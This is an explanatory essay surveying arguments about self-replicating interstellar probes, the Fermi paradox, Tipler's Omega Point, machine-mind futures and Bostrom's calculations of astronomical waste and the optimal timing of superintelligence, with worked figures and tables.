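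Alex Ellery, who works on self-replicating machines at Carleton University in Ottawa, proposes error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often human cells divide. But a cap could also stop the probes from crossing the galaxy. If every hop means a new generation, a line of probes crossing the galaxy in hops of five light years needs 20,000 generations. A cap of 104, the number of doublings that would consume the galaxy, would stop the line about 500 light years from home. Ellery's 2022 estimate of 24 generations in about a million years avoids this problem, but it requires hops averaging some 4,000 light years, each lasting 40,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light.

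Probes that make short hops need some other rule, such as making no copies where another probe has already settled, and that rule has to last through 20,000 rounds of copying. A mutation that ruins a probe's ability to copy itself dies out, but one that removes only the rule leaves more descendants than its rivals. Ellery replies that predators might evolve among the probes, and that the numbers of predators and prey would then rise and fall without either dying out. That would spare some of the galaxy, but the galaxy would hardly look empty.

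If Sagan and Newman were right about the danger of self-replicating probes, their explanation requires every civilisation in the galaxy to have been prudent, because a single reckless one would have released probes that overran it. Other civilisations could hunt down runaway probes, but the hunters would need to be nearly everywhere, and we don't see them either.

Tipler supported his first two premises with the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that our own development is typical, yet he concluded that we are unique. This is a fair argument against people who accept the principle, because he derived a conclusion they deny from their own assumption. But anyone who gives up the principle has much less reason to believe that other species would build rockets, computers and probes in the order we did.

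### Slow settlers and single exceptions

Newman and Sagan had offered another answer in 1981, based on how populations spread. Unlike Tipler's probes, which always head outwards, their settlers move because their worlds fill up, and they drift into whatever space is free nearby, as animals do when they colonise new country.

Undirected movement is very slow because distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A traveller who chose each hop at random would need about 400 million hops to get as far as 20,000 hops in a straight line. A growing population spreads faster, since only the worlds ahead of the frontier have room, but each new colony has to fill before it sends anyone on. If 10,000 settlers found a colony and their numbers grow by 0.1 per cent a year, they need about 14,000 years to reach ten billion, and 20,000 such waits add up to 280 million years. With slower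 growth, or with colonies that often die out, the frontier may never get here. Newman and Sagan could therefore hold that spacefaring societies are fairly common and that none has yet reached the Earth.

Later models reach similar results in other ways. In percolation models, which Ellery reviews, each colony has only a fixed chance of founding others, so settlement can leave large unvisited gaps, and the Earth could lie in one. Ellery objects that all these models describe settlers driven by crowding. A probe sent to explore can move on before a planet fills up, and it needs asteroids rather than a pleasant climate.

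Hart's objection is more general. He wrote that a species devoted to spiritual contemplation might have ignored space in 600,000 BC, but it would have to be just as uninterested in 599,000 BC, and so would every other species in the galaxy. A habit that holds back 90 per cent of civilisations does not explain the empty sky if the other 10 per cent spread through the galaxy.

If 10,000 civilisations have arisen, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of never expanding, the chance that all of them stayed at home is about one in 22,000. If there have been only ten, each with a 90 per cent chance, it is 35 per cent. The calculation treats their choices as independent. A common obstacle, such as some unknown reason why machines cannot copy themselves reliably for millions of years, would stop 10,000 civilisations as easily as ten. Hart and Tipler have a good case against a crowded galaxy of able and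 varied species, and a weak one against a handful of quiet neighbours. (Later statistical models of expanding civilisations try to put numbers on this.)

Hart also predicted that cultures descended from ours will probably occupy most of the galaxy's habitable planets. He drew this from his conclusion that we are alone, but it does not follow without the view of motives that he relied on in the rest of his argument. His evidence for that view came from one species, humans, who had settled every part of the globe they could.

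### The machines today, and where a probe could hide

Tipler wrote in 1979 that computers, not rockets, were holding us back. Computing has since advanced enormously, but nobody has built a machine that mines raw material and makes a complete working copy of itself. The difficulty is the variety of parts. A few common metals make up most of a robot's weight, but it also needs motors, sensors, bearings and chips, and every machine that makes those parts must be able to make its own parts too. The conference abstract *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* describes work on 3D-printing entire robotic machines from materials found in space. Ellery argued in 2022 that self-replicating probes are "imminent", and expects self-replication to arrive before interstellar engines. Partial replication, in which a lunar factory makes its heavy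 parts and imports the rest, looks like a more realistic first step.

The fourth premise, that no probes are here, has had little testing. Freitas, who called the whole argument a "sophism" in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), had already looked for probes. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* mentions the photographs that he and Valdes took of two stable points in the Moon's orbit, where a probe could stay with little effort. They found no probes. Such a search can reveal an object parked in those regions, but not one buried on the Moon or sitting among the asteroids.

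Tipler expected visitors to have left the asteroid belt full of debris. By Freitas's figures, the factory would process about 60 billion tons of ore to make one probe, less than a ten-thousandth of the mass of a moon 100 kilometres across. Nobody has surveyed the asteroids closely enough to rule out a hole of that size, and Ellery thinks it would be hard to tell old mining there from natural damage. But a factory that ran for a billion years would have made two million probes from ore equal to about a twentieth of the entire belt, so the lack of a close survey leaves room only for probes that stopped copying early.

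Ellery would search the Moon first, because he thinks it would make a good manufacturing base. He also thinks visitors could have built simple nuclear reactors there from local materials. The reactors would have stopped working long ago, but they would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the ground. According to Centauri Dreams, software has already picked out debris from human missions in pictures taken by NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, and could search the same images for alien artifacts. It would not find anything buried. Ellery suspects a probe might have left a universal constructor under the soil, as a gift to whoever became able to dig it up, in return for the materials it took.

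## 1986 to 2005: machine minds as the destiny of the universe

In 1980 Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to argue that we are alone in the galaxy. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), which Lovelock later drew on, Tipler and the British astronomer John Barrow described how such probes from Earth could settle the entire universe, and how the minds descended from them would never stop thinking. Earlier writers had mostly argued that a future like this was possible, but Barrow and Tipler asked what physics would have to be like if it were inevitable.

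### Three anthropic principles

An anthropic principle relates the features of the universe to the existence of observers in it. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the term in 1974 and gave it a weak and a strong version. Barrow and Tipler reworded both and added a final one:

- *Weak:* the values we observe for physical quantities are not all equally probable. We can observe only values that allow "sites where carbon-based life can evolve", in a universe old enough for life to have evolved already.
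- *Strong:* the properties of the universe have to be ones that "allow life to develop within it" sooner or later.
- *Final:* intelligent information-processing "must come into existence in the Universe", and from then on "it will never die out".

The weak anthropic principle is a reminder to consider how evidence was selected. Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, compares it to remembering the mesh size of a fishing net. If small fish can swim through the holes, a catch with none under six inches is little evidence that the sea has none. Barrow and Tipler argue that stars take roughly ten billion years to make and scatter carbon, so any universe with people in it has been expanding for about that long and is at least ten billion light years across. The universe's size is therefore weak evidence for other civilisations, since it would have to be this big to contain "just one lonely outpost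 of life".

None of this implies anything about the future. Two universes could have the same history up to today, but intelligence could last forever in one, while in the other an asteroid kills everyone next century and no intelligent species ever appears again. The weak principle holds in both, because each is old enough to have produced carbon-based observers and has done so. The final principle holds only in the first, so it cannot follow from the weak one. It doesn't follow from the strong one either, because life developed in both universes.

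Barrow and Tipler treated the final anthropic principle as a postulate whose consequences physicists could test, and did not claim to have derived it. They warned that both it and the strong principle were "quite speculative". They reasoned that if life had to appear, for some unknown reason, it would make little sense for it to die out before it had any effect on the universe at large. That argument will persuade only someone who already thinks that life appeared for a purpose. In his 1986 review in *The New York Review of Books*, Martin Gardner proposed renaming the final principle the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle.

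Carter also devised an anthropic argument against expecting humanity to have a long future. Ćirković explains it with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. You draw a ball without knowing which urn is which, and get number 7. That result is 100,000 times more likely from the small urn. The argument treats people as balls numbered in order of birth. Being about the sixty-billionth person is ten million times more likely if 100 billion people ever live than if settling the galaxy brings the total to 10¹⁸. Many philosophers reject this "doomsday argument" because it treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Still, a person who accepts anthropic reasoning has no special reason to expect that intelligence will last forever.

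### The Omega Point

In Dyson's account, minds survive by cooling and slowing down in a universe that expands forever. Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, proposed instead that the universe would stop expanding and collapse, and that its minds would become hotter and faster until the last moment, which he named the Omega Point after Teilhard de Chardin's idea. He thought that with unlimited computing these minds could simulate everyone who had ever lived, which he called resurrection.

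A finite time can contain infinitely many thoughts if each takes less time than the one before. If the first takes a second, the next half a second and the next a quarter, the thinker has had infinitely many thoughts before two seconds are up. More generally, let τ be the time left before the end. If the rate of thought rises as 1/τ, the total is

∫ dτ/τ

which grows without limit as τ approaches zero. An even collapse does not heat up fast enough for this. Its temperature rises only as 1/√τ near the end, so by Dyson's rule, which makes the rate of thought proportional to temperature, the total is finite. Tipler therefore needed a collapse that was faster in some directions than in others.

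Such a collapse could supply the energy. Gravitational energy is negative, and it becomes more negative as things fall together. According to Tipler, the total energy of a closed universe (one that is finite but has no edge) is always zero, so the positive energy available to its inhabitants must rise to match. An uneven collapse also makes the sky hotter in some directions than in others, and an engine can run on the temperature difference.

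Keeping the minds in contact is harder. If the universe collapses evenly, light from one region soon has no time to reach the others, so a civilisation breaks up into isolated patches, each with a finite number of thoughts left. In the simplest closed universe, light can go all the way round only once between the Big Bang and the final collapse. Tipler wanted it to go round infinitely many times, so his minds would steer the collapse to let light circle the universe first in one direction and then in another. Tipler's *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007) adds that this would take an infinite number of adjustments. Because the collapse is chaotic, small pushes could have large effects, but the minds would have to be spread throughout the universe to make them. According to Gardner's account of the 1986 book, life has to settle about half the universe by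 the time the expansion stops, and the rest during the contraction.

Tipler also argued that physics makes endless thought necessary, not just possible. Under unitarity, a rule of quantum mechanics, a complete description of the present fixes the past as well as the future, so information never disappears. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes evaporate and destroy the information that fell into them. A universe that lasted long enough for black holes to evaporate would break the rule, so Tipler concluded that ours must collapse first. He argued that it must also collapse without horizons, the boundaries that light cannot cross, and that this is extremely improbable unless intelligent life steers the collapse. He concluded that intelligent life must survive to the end.

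The astronomer Martin Rees objected that many physicists, himself included, do not accept Hawking's calculation. Tipler replied that his is the only solution to the problem that needs no new laws of physics. But physicists already expect to need a new theory to describe the centre of a black hole, and a gap in present theory is poor evidence about how the universe will end.

### The predictions, and the discovery of 1998

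Tipler made predictions that others could check. According to *The Physics of Immortality*, a 1998 mailing-list post about his book of the same name, he stated that a single failed prediction would refute the theory. The post lists his predictions of a closed universe and of two particle masses. Clark (2001), in *Re: Tipler's Conjectures*, adds one about the Hubble constant, the universe's current rate of expansion.

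| Quantity | Tipler's prediction | What physicists found |
|---|---|---|
| Fate of the universe | It is closed and will collapse | Its expansion is speeding up |
| Hubble constant, in kilometres per second per megaparsec | At most 45 | About 70 |
| Mass of the top quark | 165 to 205 GeV | About 173 GeV |
| Mass of the Higgs boson | 200 to 240 GeV | About 125 GeV |

Tipler successfully predicted the top quark's mass, even though an early report at the time had put it at 135 GeV. His prediction for the Higgs boson clearly failed, as The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011) observed when the first signs of the particle emerged.

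The discovery in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating was a bigger problem for the Omega Point, which requires a collapse. Dark energy makes up about 70 per cent of the energy in the universe today, and matter about 30 per cent. When distances have doubled, matter will be an eighth as dense, but dark energy, if it is constant, will be as dense as it is now. The ratio of dark energy to matter will then be about 19 to 1, up from just over 2 to 1 today, so gravity cannot reverse the expansion. Acceleration also produces the kind of horizon that Tipler had to eliminate. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* (2002), Ćirković called a collapse "highly unlikely" and pointed out that astronomers had never found nearly enough matter to cause one. Even if dark energy faded away, a universe without enough matter would keep expanding, only more slowly.

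In Horgan's interview *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler said that he had expected an acceleration but had placed it in the contracting phase, which he called "the worst mistake of my life". He also conceded in 2007 that his theory is false if the acceleration goes on forever, and proposed that our descendants will stop it. In his account, the Higgs field gives empty space an enormous negative energy, which a positive constant almost cancels. Some energy is left over because there is more matter than antimatter, and this drives the acceleration. Fusing hydrogen releases only 0.7 per cent of its energy, so Tipler expected civilisations to learn to convert matter entirely into energy. As they used up the matter, the leftover energy would vanish and the universe would contract.

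By Tipler's own figures, the two terms have to cancel to about one part in 10⁵⁵, and he assumed that they do. The matter must also disappear everywhere, including places that no ship from Earth can reach. Tipler therefore concluded that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in every region ten billion light years across, each burning the matter in its own region. He inferred that these species exist because his predicted ending required them, and they would all have to burn their matter without being able to agree on a plan.

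Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) counts a speculation as scientific if there are strong reasons to expect that observations will support or refute it. Tipler's 1994 Omega Point theory met that standard, and observations later refuted it. The revised version is much harder to check, although Tipler suggested one experiment to test its particle physics by seeing whether the background radiation passes through poor conductors more easily than ordinary heat does.

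Ćirković and Bostrom (2000), in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, treated the final anthropic principle similarly. They dropped the claim that intelligence must arise, kept the claim that it never dies out, and concluded that dark energy refutes the second claim for any single universe. Intelligence could still survive if new universes keep forming and travel between them is possible. But then visitors from some much older universe should have reached ours, which raises Fermi's question again on a larger scale.

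### From cheaper computers to a universe full of mind

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an argument that did not depend on how the universe ends. In *Mind Children* (1988) he started from the falling price of computing. By his figures, the amount of computing a dollar could buy had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900. He expected machines to match human minds, improve themselves, leave the Earth and turn the matter they found into better computers. In *Robot* (1999) he described this expansion as a region of thinking matter growing at close to the speed of light.

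The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the same ascent in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He divided the history of the universe into six epochs by what carries information: atoms, DNA, brains, technology, a merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally matter throughout the cosmos. In the sixth epoch the universe "wakes up", which Kurzweil called its destiny.

The trend in hardware has held up well. Moravec estimated in 1988 that a human brain does the work of ten trillion computer operations a second, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed by 2030. A $700 graphics card passed it in 2017. His estimate for the brain was rough, because he worked out how much computing it would take to do what the retina does and scaled that up to the whole brain. He later raised the figure to 100 trillion, and Kurzweil preferred ten thousand trillion. But on Moravec's trend a thousandfold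 error makes a difference of only twenty years, so the uncertainty affects the date much more than the conclusion.

Fast hardware also needs capable software. Training on huge amounts of data has since produced much of it, and machines now do a great deal of intellectual work that only people could do in 1988. Moravec had noticed that it is easier to make computers pass reasoning tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and handle objects. A self-replicating probe would need both kinds of ability, since it has to find ore and repair its own machinery without human help.

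Moravec argued that competition would make such machines spread. Those that claim more matter and energy leave more descendants, so in time most machines will come from lines that expanded. This is Hart's point about exceptions again, and it is a good one as long as nobody can stop machines at the frontier from expanding. It does not guarantee that the machines that spread will think very much, because selection at the frontier favours whatever copies itself fastest, which might be a fairly simple machine.

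The exponential growth that made the forecast persuasive would end before the sixth epoch properly begins, so the trend on Earth is not evidence for the step to the cosmos. The speed of light limits this growth, as it does in Kardashev's forecast. Suppose the world's computers use 10¹¹ watts, and that this doubles every two years. After about a century they would need the whole output of the Sun. A sphere of settled stars that grows at the speed of light then takes 260 years to double its volume when its radius is 1,000 light years, and 260 million years when its radius is a billion light years.

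Kurzweil recognised that the speed of light might be a limit, and hoped that future intelligence would find a way around it. If it can't, the destiny he described is impossible for most of the universe, because the affectable universe, the region we could ever influence, is only about 4.5 per cent of the volume we can observe.

The epochs add little support. Four of them describe the past, and the known transitions to life, brains and technology happened on one planet. An author looking back from the present also tends to pick more milestones from recent times, which makes history seem to speed up. A universe full of computers would be awake only if the computers had experiences, which is a separate question from whether they would be good successors.

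### Turning inward, and leaving biology behind

John Smart, a systems theorist, drew a different future from the same trends. He pointed out that computers improve by getting smaller, denser and more efficient, and argued that brains and cells had done something similar before them. If this continues, the most advanced minds will end up in tiny, extremely dense systems, perhaps something like black holes, and will have little interest in the space outside. He set out the wider theory in a chapter of Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009). Vidal similarly contrasts the Kardashev scale with one of Barrow's, which ranks civilisations by how small an object they can manipulate.

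Smart's minds would have a reason to stay close together because they think so fast. A mind that thinks a million times faster than ours would experience the wait for an answer from the nearest star as more than eight million years, so it could hardly hold a conversation with distant colonies. Smart's view would also explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, as long as every civilisation turns inward.

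He argued that they all would, by analogy with an embryo, which develops into much the same form every time despite accidents. But we have seen only one technological civilisation, and nobody can tell from a single case which parts of its history were inevitable. That civilisation has also used more and more energy for computing even as its chips have shrunk. A dense mind that stayed at home could still use fuel from elsewhere, and could send simple machines to fetch it. It is also unclear how a mind could use a black hole, since nothing that falls in can send a signal back out.

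Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, asked what kind of minds exist elsewhere, whether or not they spread. He argued in the early 2000s that other civilisations could be billions of years older than ours, and that over such periods culture changes minds far more than biology does. The introduction to *Cosmos and Culture* notes that people 10,000 years ago were biologically much like us but lived very differently. Dick also assumed that a civilisation will improve its intelligence whenever it can. Over millions of years this would probably lead it to replace biological brains with something better, so most intelligence in old civilisations would be "postbiological".

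The assumption about improvement is open to doubt, since a society might value its bodies or fear what would replace them. But the conclusion can hold despite many exceptions. Suppose that out of 1,000 civilisations, 990 stay biological and last 10,000 years each, while ten become machines and last a billion years each. The machine civilisations would last a combined ten billion years, and the biological ones about ten million. Anyone who came across a civilisation at a random moment would therefore be about a thousand times more likely to find machines than biological life.

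This depends on at least a few civilisations lasting a very long time, for which we have no evidence yet. It doesn't require them to spread. A postbiological civilisation might fill a galaxy, as Moravec expected, or stay around its original star for a billion years.

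## 2002 and 2003: unused stars counted as lost lives

Moravec and Kurzweil expected the universe to fill with minds. If that is only a possibility, people can delay it or lose it altogether. The astronomer Milan Ćirković estimated what would be lost in 2002. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used such estimates to argue about what people ought to do.

### The light that nobody uses

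In an expanded version of his 2002 article, Ćirković imagines a civilisation whose astronomers see no limit to how long it can last or how far it can grow. Its people are in no hurry to settle space, and spend their time on art and the quality of life. Then the astronomers discover dark energy, which means that their descendants will have only a finite number of thoughts. If the civilisation wants that number to be as large as possible, it should start settling other stars soon. Ćirković believed humanity was making the same discovery.

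For his estimate, he assumed that our descendants will eventually use all the energy in the local supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters around the Milky Way. He also assumed that no other civilisation there started before us, and that settlement will follow the same course whenever it begins. On these assumptions, any starlight that escapes in the meantime is lost.

1. The supercluster shines at least 10¹² times as brightly as the Sun, so in a century it gives off about 10⁴⁸ joules.
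2. At the temperature of today's background radiation, that energy could process about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits.
3. Ćirković supposed that a civilisation could put a tenth of this to use, or 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits.
4. He divided by 10²³ bits per person, a figure he took from Dyson, and concluded that each century of delay costs 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lives.

The last step is wrong because Dyson's figure is for a single moment of consciousness, which lasts about a second. A 100-year life has about three billion such moments, so the loss should be about 1.6 × 10³⁷ lives per century.

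Bostrom objected instead that the method was far too optimistic to give the lower bound he wanted, a figure that the true loss would almost certainly exceed. The method assumes that a civilisation could do useful work with the energy that now goes to waste, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

### Bostrom's count

Bostrom instead multiplied the number of stars by what engineers had argued they could build around each one. He took the Virgo Supercluster, also called the Local Supercluster, to have 10¹³ stars. For each star he used an estimate of 10⁴² computer operations a second, based on designs for molecular machinery. He put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second or less, well above Moravec's figure, and thought that simulating a person's surroundings would add little to this. He also made a more cautious count, with ten billion biological people around each star, for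 readers who doubt that software can be a person.

| | Minds running as software | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay, at 100 years each | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10¹³ |

The figures in the last row are the per-century figures divided by about 3.2 billion, the number of seconds in a century. Bostrom rounds 3 × 10²⁸ up to 10²⁹ and describes the biological figure as over ten trillion.

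With the mistake corrected, Ćirković's estimate is close to Bostrom's. It works out to about 26 watts per person, compared with about 40 watts for Bostrom's if every star shines like the Sun. Most of the remaining difference comes from the amount of starlight, since Ćirković used a trillion Suns and Bostrom ten trillion stars.

None of these lives would have begun this century, because even light takes millions of years to reach the nearest large galaxy. Delay still matters because settlers who leave a century later will find every star a century older, with a century less light left.

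### Why the argument favours safety

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that preventing extinction matters more than speeding up technological progress. On the software count, a research grant that brought settlement forward by one second would add 10²⁹ lives, but a delay loses only a tiny share of the future, while extinction loses all of it.

Suppose that the settled stars would support a steady number of people for L years, and that the chance of ever settling them is p. Waiting d years loses a fraction d/L of that future. Raising p by one percentage point makes up for the wait if

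p × d/L = 0.01, or d = 0.01 × L/p

If L is a billion years and p is close to 1, d is 10 million years. Many stars last longer than a billion years, and a lower p also makes d larger, so Bostrom says that cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". Galaxies also drift out of reach while we wait, but Ord later estimated that we lose only about one part in five billion of them a year, so losing one per cent would take some 50 million years.

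With the same billion years, a ten-year delay does as much harm as adding one in 100 million to the risk of extinction. On this view, a project that brings settlement forward by ten years does harm if it adds more than that to the risk. Bostrom recommended that utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on well-being, follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" He went too far in claiming that even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its date, since a change of one in a trillion matters only as much as a delay of about nine hours. Critics later asked whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities.

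Ćirković had argued for settling space quickly because he thought a civilisation confined to one planet is easier to destroy, so delay prolongs the danger. His position is compatible with Bostrom's if settling space makes people safer. Bostrom's utilitarian would then support early settlement because it reduces risk, and would hardly care about the starlight it saves.

### Changing the assumptions

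Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption, meaning that it is easy to accept. Most people think that ordinary lives today are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably provide conditions at least as good. If the average life would instead be miserable, the total value becomes negative, and every second of delay prevents 10²⁹ bad lives. If software has no experiences, only the estimate for biological lives applies.

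The argument also requires an important part of what matters to grow in proportion to the population, though Bostrom allows that some goods, such as diversity, may grow more slowly. If all value grew with the logarithm of the population instead, a supercluster of 10²³ people would be only 2.3 times as good as an Earth with 10¹⁰. Extinction would still be terrible, but more than two fifths of the value it destroyed would be on Earth.

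Time-discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive, weakens the argument much more. Bostrom says the argument can accommodate some discounting, but the exchange rate between risk and delay holds only if there is almost none. At a discount rate of one per cent a year, the whole future is worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years, so a percentage point of risk is worth one year of delay. The figure of 10 million years holds only if the rate is no higher than about a billionth per year. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting, though he suspects they may need some if our actions can affect infinitely many people.

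Finally, the stars are wasted only if nobody else would use them. Bostrom chose the Virgo Supercluster partly because another civilisation is more likely to have claimed part of a larger region. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* calculates how much we would add if our existence is evidence that observers are common. On average, others would already have taken 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time we arrived, and would eventually take about 70 per cent of the rest. Only 1.5 per cent would stay empty without us. Counting only that share divides Bostrom's totals by 67, which changes little because they are so large. Whether our extinction would waste the other 98.5 per cent depends on whether the other civilisations would use it well.

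### People who are alive now

In 2003 Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, which holds that lives that never begin are no loss. If nobody then alive would live to see the stars settled, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That would be a vast disaster, but he put it in the same range as poverty and disease, so reducing the risk of extinction would be one important cause among several.

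He thought, however, that there was at least a one per cent chance that some people alive at the time would benefit. Medicine might learn to stop ageing, and forecasts of technology are too unreliable to rule it out. More money does little for someone who is already rich, but a much longer life and greater mental powers might keep adding to a person's well-being. People alive at the time could miss these benefits if a catastrophe killed everyone or if they died of old age first.

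Speed matters much more on a person-affecting view. On an aggregative view, settling space a century late loses only a tiny fraction of the total value, and new people count as much as the old. On a person-affecting view, nobody can replace those who died waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to 0.8 per cent of the world's population each year. If those who survive the transition can expect enormously long lives, cutting the risk by one percentage point makes up for a little over a year of delay.

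Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked this case out in detail for machine intelligence far beyond human ability. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At about 0.07 per cent a year, that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it at once has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

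(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever x is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33 per cent.

Few people would play those odds if they could wait for better ones, so Bostrom next let safety research reduce the danger over time. Waiting gives the researchers longer, but some people die before the launch. With p as the risk of launching today, r as the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ as the death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay in years is

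t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay if the result is negative. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, this gives:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
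| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, researchers soon finish most of the work of reducing it, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme.

On an aggregative view, the same method gives a much longer best delay. If a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay loses only a billionth of the future, and nothing else threatens humanity, the best delay is about 160 years instead of eight months. It drops to about 50 years if there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year of extinction from another cause, which a successful launch would remove. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already weighed background dangers against the risk of a launch. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational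 gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even more risk.

Bostrom's short delays depend heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40 a year. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With today's death rate, the eight-month delay becomes roughly ten years.

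The average also doesn't show who would die and who would benefit. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of people who die, so a launch that was certain to kill 90 per cent of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years each would pass the simple test. Later versions of his model give less weight to extra years in an already long life, which supports somewhat more caution, but they don't address whether anyone may impose such a trade on those who would die. He does take into account that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

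Discounting at three per cent a year usually lengthens the delay, because it reduces the value of the later centuries. But it can shorten the delay if life after the launch would be so much better that waiting for it is a serious loss.

His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should quickly build a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for a few months or years before fully releasing it. He expects safety to improve fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help with their work. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He also says that his models alone don't support any particular policy.

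In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper feared that people would quote its slogans and ignore its limits. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, and that it may be one part of a more complicated ethics. His paper leaves out the interests of future generations, which were the basis of his case for safety in 2003.

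### The larger totals of 2014

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) again added up potential lives and reached a far larger total. He now included every star that probes could reach, which is about 10¹⁸ if the probes travel at half the speed of light and about 10²⁰ if they travel at 99 per cent of it. He also counted all the lives that those stars could ever support, whereas the 2003 paper had given the loss from each century or second of delay.

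| | 2003, per century | 2014, whole future |
|---|---|---|
| Biological people | 10²³ | 10³⁵ |
| Minds running as software | 10³⁸ | 10⁵⁸ |

For biological people, he supposed that a tenth of the stars have a planet that settlers could make habitable, and that each planet would hold a billion people for a billion years. Multiplying 10¹⁹ planets by 10⁹ people and 10⁷ centuries gives 10³⁵ centuries of human life. This assumes a hundredth as many people per star as he had in 2003, and he thought settlers could raise the total enormously by building artificial habitats.

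Bostrom estimated that the stars could power 10⁸⁵ operations, and that a 100-year life run as software would take about 10²⁷. This estimate counts ten million times as many stars as the 2003 one, shining for about 300 million centuries. He also assumed computers close to Landauer's limit, which do about 100,000 times as many operations with the same starlight, and multiplied by ten his estimate of the computing a brain requires. Together these changes turn the 2003 figure of 10³⁸ lives into 3 × 10⁵⁷, or about 10⁵⁸.

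Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, points out that Bostrom's totals are for how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. He estimates that humanity would have about 100 trillion future lives if it never left the Earth, based on 11 billion people a century for a million years. Allowing for space settlement, he expects about 10³⁰. This implies that Bostrom's larger figure has almost no chance of being reached, since even a one in a trillion chance of 10⁵⁸ lives would add 10⁴⁶ to the expected total.

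It is also hard to know what a count of lives means for minds very unlike ours. A reader commenting on *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a LessWrong post that reproduces Bostrom's 2014 calculation, notes that digital minds might copy themselves, live almost forever, or form swarms with no clear individuals. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁸⁵ operations does not depend on how anyone divides them into lives, but it does depend on the number of stars within reach. Ord's range for the affectable universe, 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, would make it 10 to 1,000 times larger.

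## 2013 to 2026: how much of the universe could be reached

All these totals depend on how many stars a civilisation can reach. Armstrong and Sandberg outlined an engineering plan that begins with dismantling Mercury and ends with a probe on its way to every galaxy within range. Ord used cosmology to calculate the limit that the expansion of space sets for any plan. All three assumed that dark energy is constant, but since 2024 astronomers have found some evidence that it is weakening.

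### A 30-gram payload and its brakes

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that they can automate any task they can do. The first assumption is their basis for a replicator (the part of the probe that copies itself) weighing only 30 grams. They picture it landing on an asteroid, unfolding solar collectors, moving like a centipede and drawing materials out of the rock as roots do. They compare it to an acorn, which is generous, because an acorn has soil, air and water around it and only has to make an oak, while the replicator has to make metals, electronics and eventually launchers.

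A launcher at home gives the probe its speed, so the probe carries fuel only for braking. The relativistic rocket equation gives the weight of that fuel:

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its weight before braking and m₁ its weight afterwards. The exhaust speed depends on how much of the fuel's mass turns into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a launch speed to suit each fuel:

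| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust speed, as a share of light speed | 4% | 8% | 57% |
| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Weight of each probe at launch | 35 tons | 15 tons | 5 kg |
| Greatest reach, in billions of light years | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
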